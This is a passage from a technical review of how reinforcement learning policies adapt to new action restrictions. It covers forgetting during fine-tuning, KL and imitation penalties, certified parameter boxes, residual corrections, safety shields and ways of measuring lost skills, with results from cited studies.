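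This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the restrictions. An adversary can lower the best achievable score, but it can't stop an agent from learning to reach that score. The poker agents had no such guarantee because their opponents were also learning, which kept changing the consequences of each action. The method needs a table of all states, which is impractical for most robots.

Learning can become much harder if the agent sees the permitted actions only one step at a time and which actions are permitted depends on what it did before. Drago and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret then grows by a factor of at least about $2^{A/4}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 20 actions, $2^{A/4}$ is 32.

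### Giving the actions back

In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed actions in a task with no adversary or opponent. Their agent had to cross an empty room, first with seven actions, then five, then three, and trained for 3 million steps at each stage. They then tested it with each of the three action sets, as if an operator had lifted the restrictions.

When the researchers removed actions, the agent's average return after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.52. A baseline with access to all the action sets throughout training reached 0.94. When the researchers added actions instead, the average return after fine-tuning was 0.86.

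The agent's low score after the four removed actions were restored is surprising, because it could have ignored them and crossed the room with the other three. Training probably didn't directly correct the network's scores for those four actions while the rest of the network changed, so the agent may have chosen them at the wrong times once they came back.

Elastic weight consolidation, a common safeguard that limits changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks, didn't help and averaged 0.39. Pan and colleagues' two-part policy did better, averaging 0.80. The first part outputs a code for an intended change in the environment, and the second turns this code into one of the available actions.

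## What fine-tuning erases: NetHack and two grid worlds

Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned agents did badly when they got their old actions back. Fine-tuning can also damage skills that have nothing to do with the missing actions. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that this damage occurs in states the policy doesn't visit early in fine-tuning, because training in other states changes shared parameters.

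They divide a task into close states, which the agent meets soon after the start, and far states, which it reaches only by getting through the close ones. Suppose a policy is good in the far states and poor in the close ones. At first, nearly all its training data come from close states. Each update improves its behaviour there but also changes its behaviour in the far states, with almost no data from those states to correct the change. By the time the agent reaches them, it may have to relearn the old skill.

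Supervised learning usually avoids this within a single task because it draws shuffled examples from a fixed dataset, so training keeps covering every part of the task. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions determine which states it visits, so a small weakness near the start of the task can prevent it from collecting data on everything that follows.

One of the study's examples has only two parameters, $w$ and $b$. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes $o = -c$ on the way out and $o = c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability

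$$\sigma(w\,o + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At first the agent knows only the return trip. An update on the way out that raises the score $w\,o+b$ there by $1+c^2$ also raises the score on the way back by $1-c^2$. Suppose training on the return trip started with $w$ and $b$ at zero and ended with the agent stepping the wrong way 0.7% of the time. If $c$ is 0.5, teaching it to go right 95% of the time on the way out raises its error rate on the way back to 20%. If $c$ is 0.1, the error rate rises to 94%, because the two trips look almost the same. If $c$ is 1, training on the way out doesn't change the error rate on the way back. Wołczyk and colleagues also found in their experiments that forgetting was worse for small $c$, and that it was worse when the apple was further away.

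### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The base policy was a 33-million-parameter network that another team had trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program. The policy scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, so the deeper levels were its far states.

Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned this policy with a version of PPO, using increases in the game score as the reward. They then played 1,000 games with the final policy from each run.

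| Training | Average score | Average dungeon depth |
|---|---|---|
| From random parameters | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with imitation of old behaviour | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning lost 88% of the base policy's score and ended below a policy trained from scratch. Kickstarting, which penalises the policy for departing from its old behaviour, doubled the base policy's score. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the runs with retention methods such as kickstarting also left out a bonus for random behaviour, but a bonus that small seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

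To check whether forgetting was responsible, they saved 200 games when AutoAscend first entered level 4 and 200 more at the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch with box-pushing puzzles, then started the fine-tuned policies from these saves. Plain fine-tuning did poorly on both. Solving Sokoban brings no immediate points, though it unlocks equipment that helps much later, so the policy got little reward for relearning it.

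In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with a maze of rooms, the base policy had trained only from Room 7 onwards and now had to start from the first room. As it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its old level. When the agent was trained to imitate its old behaviour, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout.

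The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to complete four stages in a row. The base policy knew only the last two. With plain fine-tuning, it learned the whole task no faster than a policy trained from scratch, while fine-tuning with imitation reached an 80% success rate. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct movements in the last stage, but its success rate there was already zero. Partial forgetting can therefore make a skill fail completely when it needs a long run of correct actions.

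### Methods that preserve old behaviour

Imitation and kickstarting both add a penalty to the training objective. They measure how far the new policy has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for action probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and large when $q$ gives little probability to an action that $p$ often takes. With $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, the two penalties are

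$$L_{\text{imitation}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{B}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\parallel\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{kickstarting}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\parallel\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The two methods differ only in where the states come from. Imitation uses a set $\mathcal{B}$ of states stored before fine-tuning, so the policy keeps practicing skills that it currently has no chance to use. Kickstarting uses the states that the policy visits now, so it had trouble preserving the Sokoban skill, which the policy seldom needed early in training.

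Kickstarting worked best in NetHack because the base policy was reasonably good in all the states it visited. It failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm, where it kept the policy close to its old behaviour in states where the policy had to learn something new.

A new ban creates the same difficulty. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot applies kickstarting to the choice at the start, where the robot used to go right 5% of the time. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best compromise is to go right 77% of the time, which gives a return of 5.1. With a weight of 4, the robot goes right only 22% of the time and gets a return of 2.9, only slightly more than the 2.2 it got without adaptation. Gradually removing the penalty would help. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in NetHack by halving its weight about every 35,000 training steps.

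Imitation suits a ban better if the old behaviour is still right in the stored states. For the robot arm, as few as 100 stored samples were enough to preserve good performance in the end, although it dropped further at first. Choosing the states is hard because a ban can change the right action even where it forbids nothing. For example, the mask forbids nothing at the delivery robot's starting point, but storing that state would pull the robot back towards the left-hand corridor.

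Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters, needs no stored data during fine-tuning and little extra computation. In most of Wołczyk and colleagues' tests it did better than plain fine-tuning, but it generally did worse than imitation. A parameter penalty can also block learning that would do no harm, and it tended to fail in small two-layer networks.

Replay mixes old experience into the new training data. In the robot-arm experiments, 10% of the stored experience came from the old stages, and the policy kept or regained much of its skill. Replay requires an off-policy algorithm, so an operator can't simply add it to PPO.

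Li, Ni and colleagues suggest in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* that an operator decide whether to preserve the old policy or the old data by comparing their average returns and relying on whichever is higher. Across 63 combinations of dataset and initial training method, this rule correctly predicted the result in 45 and gave the opposite of the right answer in only three. After a ban, both averages should come from behaviour that obeys it, or the comparison will favour skills the machine can no longer use.

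Li and colleagues also report that performance typically drops early in fine-tuning and recovers later, so a short run may stop while performance is still down.

### A certified box around the old parameters

A penalty only discourages change, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use a hard limit instead. Their method adapts a policy to a new task while guaranteeing that it would still act safely in the old one:

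1. The operator supplies a rule that marks unsafe actions in the old task, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. The program lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe.
2. It looks for a range around each old parameter value such that the policy stays safe for every combination of values within the ranges. Together, these ranges form a box in parameter space, and the program makes the box as large as it can.
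3. PPO trains the policy on the new task. After every update, the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

If $\theta_0$ holds the old parameters, $\alpha$ the half-widths of the box and $\hat\theta$ the parameters after an update, step 3 is

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\hat\theta,\ \theta_0-\alpha,\ \theta_0+\alpha)$$

For example, if a parameter started at 0.8 with a half-width of 0.1 and an update moves it to 1.0, clipping reduces it to 0.9.

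To certify the box, the program passes ranges of parameter values through the network and obtains a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions. In a state with $M$ safe actions, a total above $M/(M+1)$ guarantees that the most probable action is safe. With two safe actions, for instance, a total above 2/3 means that at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

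The guarantee holds only if the program can list every dangerous state, the base policy starts out safe, and the agent always takes its most probable action rather than sampling from its action probabilities.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent earns a reward of 1 for crossing a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it earns 1 for each good apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one on a 5 × 5 grid. The new task has the holes in different places in Frozen Lake and the apples in different places in Poisoned Apple. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

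| Grid world | Policy | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before fine-tuning | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Certified box | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before fine-tuning | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
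| Poisoned Apple | Plain fine-tuning | 93% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | Certified box | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the box preserved nearly all of the old reward without reducing the new-task reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, the new-task reward was slightly lower with the box (0.88) than with plain fine-tuning (1.00).

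In Poisoned Apple, the box preserved safety, but the old-task reward still fell by more than half, as it did with plain fine-tuning. The certificate only required the agent to avoid poisoned apples, which a policy can do without collecting the good ones. In Frozen Lake, avoiding holes probably protected the reward too, because an agent that avoids them on a small grid has few ways to miss the goal.

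The shield, not the box, has to enforce a new ban. The base policy often prefers the newly forbidden action, and no certified box can exist around a policy that breaks the rule. But the box could keep older safety rules intact while the policy adapts. It might also protect useful skills if an operator listed the old, good action as the only acceptable one in selected states, though nobody has tested this.

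### Would a new ban do the same damage?

None of these experiments added an action restriction. Wołczyk and colleagues made a policy start from unfamiliar states or improve on an imperfect copy of an expert, and Anisimov and colleagues changed the task. The results therefore show how fine-tuning can erase skills, but not how much it would erase after an action is banned.

The mechanism should carry over, since it requires only shared parameters and a change in which states the policy visits, and a ban often causes such a change. Once the delivery robot stops going through the loading bay, it no longer practices steering around pallets. If the forklifts leave a month later, or the same policy also runs in the second building, the policy may have lost that skill. The closest direct evidence is the low score that Pan and colleagues measured after restoring the removed actions.

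Forgetting may be mild if the ban matters in only a few situations, because the policy then spends most of its fine-tuning practicing skills the ban doesn't affect. Wołczyk and colleagues tested something similar by putting the robot arm's familiar stages at the start of the sequence. The arm had to use its old skills before it could reach anything new, and its policy forgot none of them under plain fine-tuning.

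It also helps if the policy can recognise where the ban applies, as the apple example shows for $c = 1$, but this isn't sufficient. The Frozen Lake policy received a label for the current task and still forgot the old task completely. The robot-arm policy had a separate output layer for each stage, yet it forgot the old stages because the layers underneath were shared. An operator who adds a "restriction active" signal to the policy's input should still test for forgetting.

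### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In most of the more recent work, supervised fine-tuning on recorded actions tends to damage a policy's other skills more than reinforcement learning does when the training data cover only a new task. Both studies here fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, so they might seem to favour supervised fine-tuning, but supervised learning had the advantage in NetHack because its data cover the whole task.

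In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They then tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them considerably.

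They found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base policy and the fine-tuned policy, measured on inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

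Reinforcement learning changes the policy less than supervised learning does because it samples actions from the policy and makes the successful ones more likely, whereas supervised learning moves the policy towards the actions in the data, even if they were improbable before. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by using supervised learning to train a model on the correct answers closest to the base model's own behaviour. The model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the training target seems to matter more than the algorithm.

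They also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and some conditions on the policy, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the original, as measured by the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi_0)$. In a single state, an action mask makes the smallest change by that measure that obeys the ban.

This preference for nearby solutions helps only if a good solution is nearby. The delivery robot has to reverse a confident choice, and raising the probability of going right from 0.05 to 0.95 produces a divergence of 2.65 at the start, whichever training method the operator uses.

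In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between the methods in Llama and Qwen language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They traced the difference to training on the model's own current outputs. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when they generated new data from the model at the start of each pass. Generating data only once, from the original model, didn't reduce forgetting enough.

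They also give a simple model in which the order can reverse. The old and new behaviour are two separate bell curves, and the policy has to learn the new one. If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old behaviour, and the reinforcement learning objective loses 0.70 of the overlap with that behaviour while the supervised objective loses 0.64. If the policy has two bell curves, the supervised objective loses 0.12 and the reinforcement learning objective almost nothing. Many robot controllers choose continuous actions from a single bell curve in each state, so the findings for language models may not apply to them.

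*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the NetHack results were so bad. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter robot policy simulated manipulation tasks, one after another. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. They then changed one part of this setup at a time.

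| Version | Success rate lost on earlier tasks, in points | Success on untrained tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large policy, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 78.7 | 51.5% → 1.1% |
| Small policy (12 million parameters) instead | 11.4 | 56.2% → 0% |
| No LoRA | 40.9 | 51.5% → 0% |

Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough. The NetHack network was much closer in size to the small policy and trained without LoRA. Hu and colleagues found that updates for a new task overlapped much more with directions important to old skills in the small policy than in the large one. LoRA's benefit doesn't come only from its few trainable dimensions, since a version with 16 times the usual rank lost just 0.6 points.

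Adding elastic weight consolidation to the large policy lowered its average success rate on the trained tasks from 81.2% to 66.1%, because it restricted learning and there was hardly any forgetting to prevent. An operator with a small control network probably needs a retention method, while one with a large pre-trained model may do better to use LoRA and check the results.

Supervised fine-tuning does have some advantages over reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it learned a new question-answering task faster, although it disrupted more of the model's existing internal circuits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a supervised model that outperformed its reinforcement learning counterparts on a science test outside the training data. That model learned from a related model's demonstrations, and forgetting was much broader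 when a less similar model learned from the same demonstrations. If the same holds for a policy under a new action restriction, corrections that resemble the policy's own behaviour should be safer to copy than unfamiliar ones.

### Measuring erosion

An average over environments can hide a large loss in one of them. When the delivery robot is fine-tuned in the first building until it goes right 95% of the time, its average return over both buildings rises slightly, from 5.92 to 6.00, even though its return in the second building falls by more than a third.

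Chen and colleagues report two numbers instead: the gain on the target task and the average drop on all other tasks. For an action restriction, the equivalents are

$$\text{gain} = J_A(\text{adapted}) - J_A(\pi_0^S), \qquad \text{erosion} = J_U(\pi_0) - J_U(\text{adapted})$$

where $J_A$ is the average return from starting points affected by the restriction and $J_U$ is the average from unaffected ones. The delivery robot has a gain of 3.60 and an erosion of 3.46.

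An operator can sort the starting points by running the base policy behind the shield several times from each one. If the shield never intervenes, the starting point goes into the unaffected group. This also catches starting points that only seem unaffected, such as the robot's. Places where the restriction doesn't apply, such as the second building, also belong in the unaffected group, and the operator should test them with the shield off. Both policies should run from the same starting points, so that an easy or difficult selection doesn't distort the comparison.

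Tests from the normal starting points miss some erosion, because the adapted policy no longer reaches the states where it has become worse. Starting from saved games solves this problem in NetHack. An operator can likewise save states while the base policy is running and later start the adapted policy from them. If the ban may be lifted, the saved states can include ones reached through the forbidden action.

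The tests should cover whole episodes as well as single decisions. In Frozen Lake, the policy trained with plain fine-tuning still chose safe actions in 88% of the dangerous states, but it never reached the old goal. Several versions saved during fine-tuning are also worth testing, since the last one isn't necessarily the best compromise between gaining new behavior and losing old skills.

If the old tasks are no longer available for testing, the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned policies on new data can serve as a warning of forgetting. With an action mask, the operator should calculate it from both policies' masked probabilities, because otherwise it becomes infinite wherever the base policy gave a forbidden action any probability. A low value doesn't rule out forgetting, since according to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, the divergence alone doesn't fully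 predict it.

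## A frozen policy with a learned correction

Fine-tuning can erase old skills because it changes the parameters they depend on. A residual policy leaves those parameters frozen and learns only a correction to the base policy's output.

No published experiment appears to test a learned residual under a new action restriction. In the studies below, robots used residuals to learn new motions or improve at tasks they often failed, so the results don't measure how much of the performance lost to such a restriction a residual would recover.

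### How the correction learns

*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) adds a correction $f_\theta(s)$ to the base policy's action $\pi_0(s)$ and trains only the correction's parameters $\theta$. The base policy can be anything that outputs an action, even a hand-written program, because the gradient never passes through it.

During training, the frozen policy acts as part of the environment. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the correction learns in a changed environment with

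$$T^{(\pi_0)}(s,\delta,s') = T(s,\ \pi_0(s)+\delta,\ s')$$

Here the action is the correction $\delta$, and $\delta = 0$ leaves the base policy's action unchanged. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train in this environment. The algorithm's random trials start from competent behaviour, so they are more likely to earn some reward.

In one of Silver and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target. The hand-written base policy assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. When they lowered the actual coefficient to 0.18, the policy pushed the block off the table. After a million simulator steps, the residual had learned to compensate, while a policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps didn't touch the block.

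They took two precautions to avoid making a good base policy worse. They initialised the last layer of the correction network to zero, so training began with exactly the old behaviour. They also trained the critic (the network that estimates action values) alone at first, because an untrained critic pushes the policy in arbitrary directions.

### The shield comes last

With a shield $\phi$, the machine should execute

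$$\phi\big(s,\ \pi_0(s) + f(s)\big)$$

Suppose the base policy steers at 30 degrees and the limit is 20. A correction of −12 gives 18, which the shield allows. If the shield came before the correction, it would cut 30 to 20, and a correction of +5 would then raise the angle to 25, which is over the limit.

This order makes action aliasing worse for a residual. The correction starts at zero, so the first proposals are all near 30 degrees and the car steers at 20 whatever the correction is. If the correction is limited to 5 degrees, it can never have an effect in this state. A penalty on the shield's interventions would provide a gradient but couldn't bring the proposed angle below 25. An operator could instead add the correction to the shielded action and run the shield again on the result, so that a correction of −5 gives 15 degrees. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

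For discrete actions, the program adds the correction to the base policy's scores and then masks the result, as Huang and Ontañón mask ordinary scores. A correction to a forbidden action's score therefore has no effect.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a method called residual Q-learning to calculate such a correction without the old reward function. It assumes that the base policy was optimal for that reward, so its probabilities already reflect what the reward favoured. The new policy is

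$$\pi_1(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\omega}\, e^{Q_R(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight of the old reward, $\alpha$ controls how random the policy is, and $Q_R$ is learned from $\pi_0$ and the penalties for interventions alone.

We can work this out for the delivery robot. With $\omega = 1$, no discounting and a very large penalty for proposing the shortcut, the probability of going right becomes

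$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02} = 0.72$$

The base policy rarely took the detour, so the method treats it as a poor option and steers the robot away from the left-hand corridor. The return rises from 2.2 to 4.9, which makes up 71% of the recoverable loss. But the robot that originally went right in 0.1% of deliveries would still do so in only 5%.

A residual can also serve as the shield. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a safety network takes the action proposed by a frozen policy and adds a correction to keep a robot hand safe. The operator can adjust how conservative the filter is while the robot runs. However, a learned filter lacks the guarantee provided by a filter that checks every action.

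### A humanoid that learns new motions

*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on old skills. Its base policy makes a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints copy recorded human movements. The policy blends the outputs of 12 expert networks and learned mainly from large public collections of motion recordings, including AMASS.

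They adapted this policy to new motions by freezing it and training one smaller network to correct its joint targets. The correction network received the same observations as the base policy and trained only on the new recordings. An operator who no longer has the original training data would also have only new data to train on.

Nothing in the new data shows whether a correction harms the old motions, so Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. The first is a KL penalty on the difference between the combined policy and the base policy. For a single joint whose target varies around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, a correction of size $\delta$ gives

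$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A correction of one standard deviation therefore gives a divergence of 0.5, and doubling the correction quadruples the divergence. If the divergence stays below $\varepsilon$ in every state, no correction can exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. In practice, training penalises only the average divergence over states that the adapted policy visits, so this limit doesn't necessarily hold during old motions.

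The second term, Parseval regularisation, applies to each weight matrix $W$ in the correction network except the last:

$$\left\lVert W^\top W - sI \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $s$ is a constant (2 in these experiments), and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The term discourages any layer from strongly amplifying one direction of its input. Similar states then receive similar corrections, and training becomes more stable.

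The table shows results on AMASS and on LaFan1, a collection of more dynamic motions that were new to the policy. A trial fails if the robot falls or if a hand or foot is more than 25 cm too high or too low. The position error is the average distance between points on the robot's body and where they should be.

| Version of the residual | Success, new motions | Success, old motions | Position error, new motions | Position error, old motions |
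|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 86.2% | 94.7% | 6.7 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Parseval regularisation only | 88.4% | 96.8% | 6.2 cm | 4.8 cm |
| KL penalty only | 87.8% | 97.4% | 6.4 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Both | 90.6% | 96.9% | 5.8 cm | 4.7 cm |

Each term improved success on both sets of motions. On the new motions their benefits added up, but on the old ones either term alone did about as well as both together. Adding the KL penalty to Parseval regularisation raised success on old motions by only 0.1 points, although Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the old skills. They give no spread for the success rates, so differences this small may be noise.

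Surprisingly, a penalty for departing from the old behaviour also helped with new motions. The base policy could already balance, so staying close to it may have prevented falls.

The residual with both terms learned the new motions faster than full fine-tuning and reached a higher success rate with the same number of training steps. On the old motions, it succeeded slightly less often than both the unchanged base policy and the fully fine-tuned one, but it had the lowest position errors of any adapted policy.

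Freezing the base therefore didn't preserve old skills better by every measure. Fine-tuning may have done less damage here than in NetHack because new motions also require the robot to walk and balance, so it kept practicing those skills during training.

### Bounding the correction and phasing it in

Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, studied how to keep a new correction from ruining a competent policy. Their base policies had learned simulated manipulation tasks from demonstrations, and the only reward was for completing the task. They used two safeguards:

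- The network's output lies between −1 and 1, and they multiplied it by a bound $\alpha$. The bound was 0.03 for stacking cubes and 0.2 or 0.3 for the other tasks with the same type of base policy.
- At each training step, the robot used the correction with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise followed the base policy alone. This probability rose steadily from 0 to 1 over $H$ steps. With $H$ at one million, for example, the correction was active in a quarter of steps after 250,000 steps.

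A Behavior Transformer, one type of base policy, succeeded in 15% to 78% of attempts, depending on the task. With the residual, success rose to nearly 100% on all eight tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance.

Yuan and colleagues then varied each safeguard on two tasks, stacking cubes and pushing a chair. A bound that was too small lowered the final success rate, while one that was too large slowed learning. In between, bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 for the cubes and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the chair gave similar final results. Phasing in the correction too quickly could make training fail completely, whereas phasing it in slowly only made training take longer.

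A residual without either safeguard did poorly with the Behavior Transformer. At first, random corrections pushed the robot so far off course that it never earned a reward. Later, the corrections often grew larger than the base policy's actions, leaving the base policy with little influence.

Phasing in the correction works because the base policy sometimes completes the task and earns a reward. If a new ban makes the shielded policy fail every time, the steps without a correction won't help, and the operator needs a reward for partial progress.

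The study also tested fine-tuning, which did much worse. After 100 updates guided by an untrained critic, the robot could still pick up the cube but no longer placed it accurately. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube at all. Training the critic first, as Silver and colleagues recommend, made learning unstable. Long tasks with rare rewards were part of the problem. When the base policy carried out the first 120 steps of turning a tap and fine-tuning covered only the rest, success reached 100%.

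Two of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects. In one, the base policy had learned from ten types of tap, and its residual trained on four new ones. Yuan and colleagues don't report how well the combined policies handled the old objects.

Another way to limit a correction is to let it change only part of the action. In *Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the base policy controls a robot arm that pushes and flips boxes and cubes. The residual can shift the arm's target position but not its orientation or stiffness. The residual was trained in simulation, where an attempt ended if the contact force exceeded a limit.

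On the real robot, the base policy succeeded in 89 of 90 ordinary trials, and in all 90 with the residual correction. In harder trials, with unfamiliar positions, sudden shoves or heavier objects, it succeeded in 35 of 40 without the correction and all 40 with it. If the correction made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 5% of the time. The correction also made each task 7–18% faster and lowered the average peak force during cube flipping from 10.0 to 8.5 newtons.

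The force limit resembles an action restriction, but the experiment didn't test it on a policy that had learned to exceed it. The gains came mainly in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Small corrections and confident choices

Small bounds suit these tasks because the base policies already had nearly the right motion. But after a ban, the machine may need a different route. With a cap of 1, the delivery robot's residual recovered only 24% of the loss because it couldn't reverse the choice to go left.

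Small corrections to continuous actions can add up over time, but the base policy may keep undoing them. Suppose a robot follows a line across a warehouse, and its base policy steers it back at 0.5 m/s for every metre it is off the line. A correction of at most 0.1 m/s can move the robot at most 20 cm from the line, however long it is applied. If a new keep-out zone extends a metre beyond the line, the robot needs a correction of 0.5 m/s to get round it.

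*Certify, Then Select* (2026) studies the case closest to a new ban, although it doesn't train a residual. A frozen policy steers a simulated vehicle along one of two routes, and a new keep-out zone blocks one of them. With a safety filter, the vehicle stays out of the zone but stalls at its edge, because the policy never learned to continue from there.

The remedy is to draw several short action sequences from the frozen policy, check each against the new rule, and execute the permitted sequence with the highest estimated value. The method also favours sequences that are likely to leave safe options later. The policy can therefore switch routes without retraining, provided it sometimes proposes the other route. The delivery robot that goes right once in 1,000 deliveries would need about 690 samples for a 50% chance of sampling that route at least once.

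A larger bound makes a residual more flexible but also increases the harm it can do. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) also scales its residual by an adjustable factor, tuned by experiment to balance task success against fidelity to the old behaviour. For a ban, an operator could start with a bound just large enough for the change the new route requires, then test whether the policy's existing capabilities have degraded.

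### Where to switch the correction on

A learned correction can worsen old behaviour even when the base policy is frozen, because it also acts in states where the base policy's action was already right. In the humanoid study, the residual with neither added term succeeded on 94.7% of the old motions, while the base policy alone succeeded on more than 96.9%. The correction therefore lowered the success rate by at least two percentage points.

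A gate can limit this damage by switching the correction off where it isn't needed:

$$a = \pi_0(s) + g(s)\,f(s), \qquad g(s) \in \{0,1\}$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) uses such a gate for a different purpose. Its correction improves a safe but conservative controller and switches off near the target state, where the original controller acts alone.

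For a ban, the gate must open well before the shield would intervene. If the delivery robot's correction acted only at the junction, it would be too late. The test that sorts starting points into affected and unaffected ones could also control the gate, opening it wherever the shield is likely to intervene at any time in the rest of the episode. If the test covered only the next few steps, the gate might close as soon as the robot turned away from a forbidden area. The base policy would then steer back towards the area, and the gate would open again.

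Yuan and colleagues found that only a few critical states needed adjustment, and suggested that future work identify them more precisely. A gate that applied the correction only in those states could leave most of the old behaviour unchanged, but an error in the gate could still block a necessary correction or apply a harmful one.

After a ban ends, an operator can easily remove a residual, or reverse fine-tuning by restoring a saved copy of the old parameters. The practical advantage of residuals is that one base policy can have several small corrections, one for each site or rule, and switch between them during an episode. However, the machine must run both the base network and the correction network at every step, which can take a lot of computation if the base policy is large.

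### Reweighting a frozen policy

Some operators can't collect new experience after deployment. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, combine the frozen policy with a second distribution $\rho$, trained separately on old data to favour the new goal $g$:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a \mid s,g)^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ only the frozen policy counts, and lower values give $\rho$ more influence. If both are bell curves, the combined proposal is a weighted average of their means, and a smaller standard deviation gives a mean more weight. Suppose the frozen policy proposes 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\rho$ proposes 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined proposal is 0.76. It would be 0.5 if both had the same standard deviation.

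Hossain and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running robots. They changed how much the reward depended on speed, energy use and staying upright, but did not restrict the robots' actions. Across 12 combinations of base policy and goal, the best version of the method beat the frozen policy in four, tied in five and did worse in three. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points, while the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030. All three losses occurred with goals that mostly rewarded speed, where the frozen policy was already close to its maximum.

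Reweighting harmed stronger base policies most. It lowered the return in 41 of 45 tests of policies trained on recordings that included expert behaviour. One walking robot's return dropped from 4,920 to 78 even with $\alpha$ at 0.9, because it kept falling over. At the other extreme, a policy that had never solved its maze still failed every time after reweighting.

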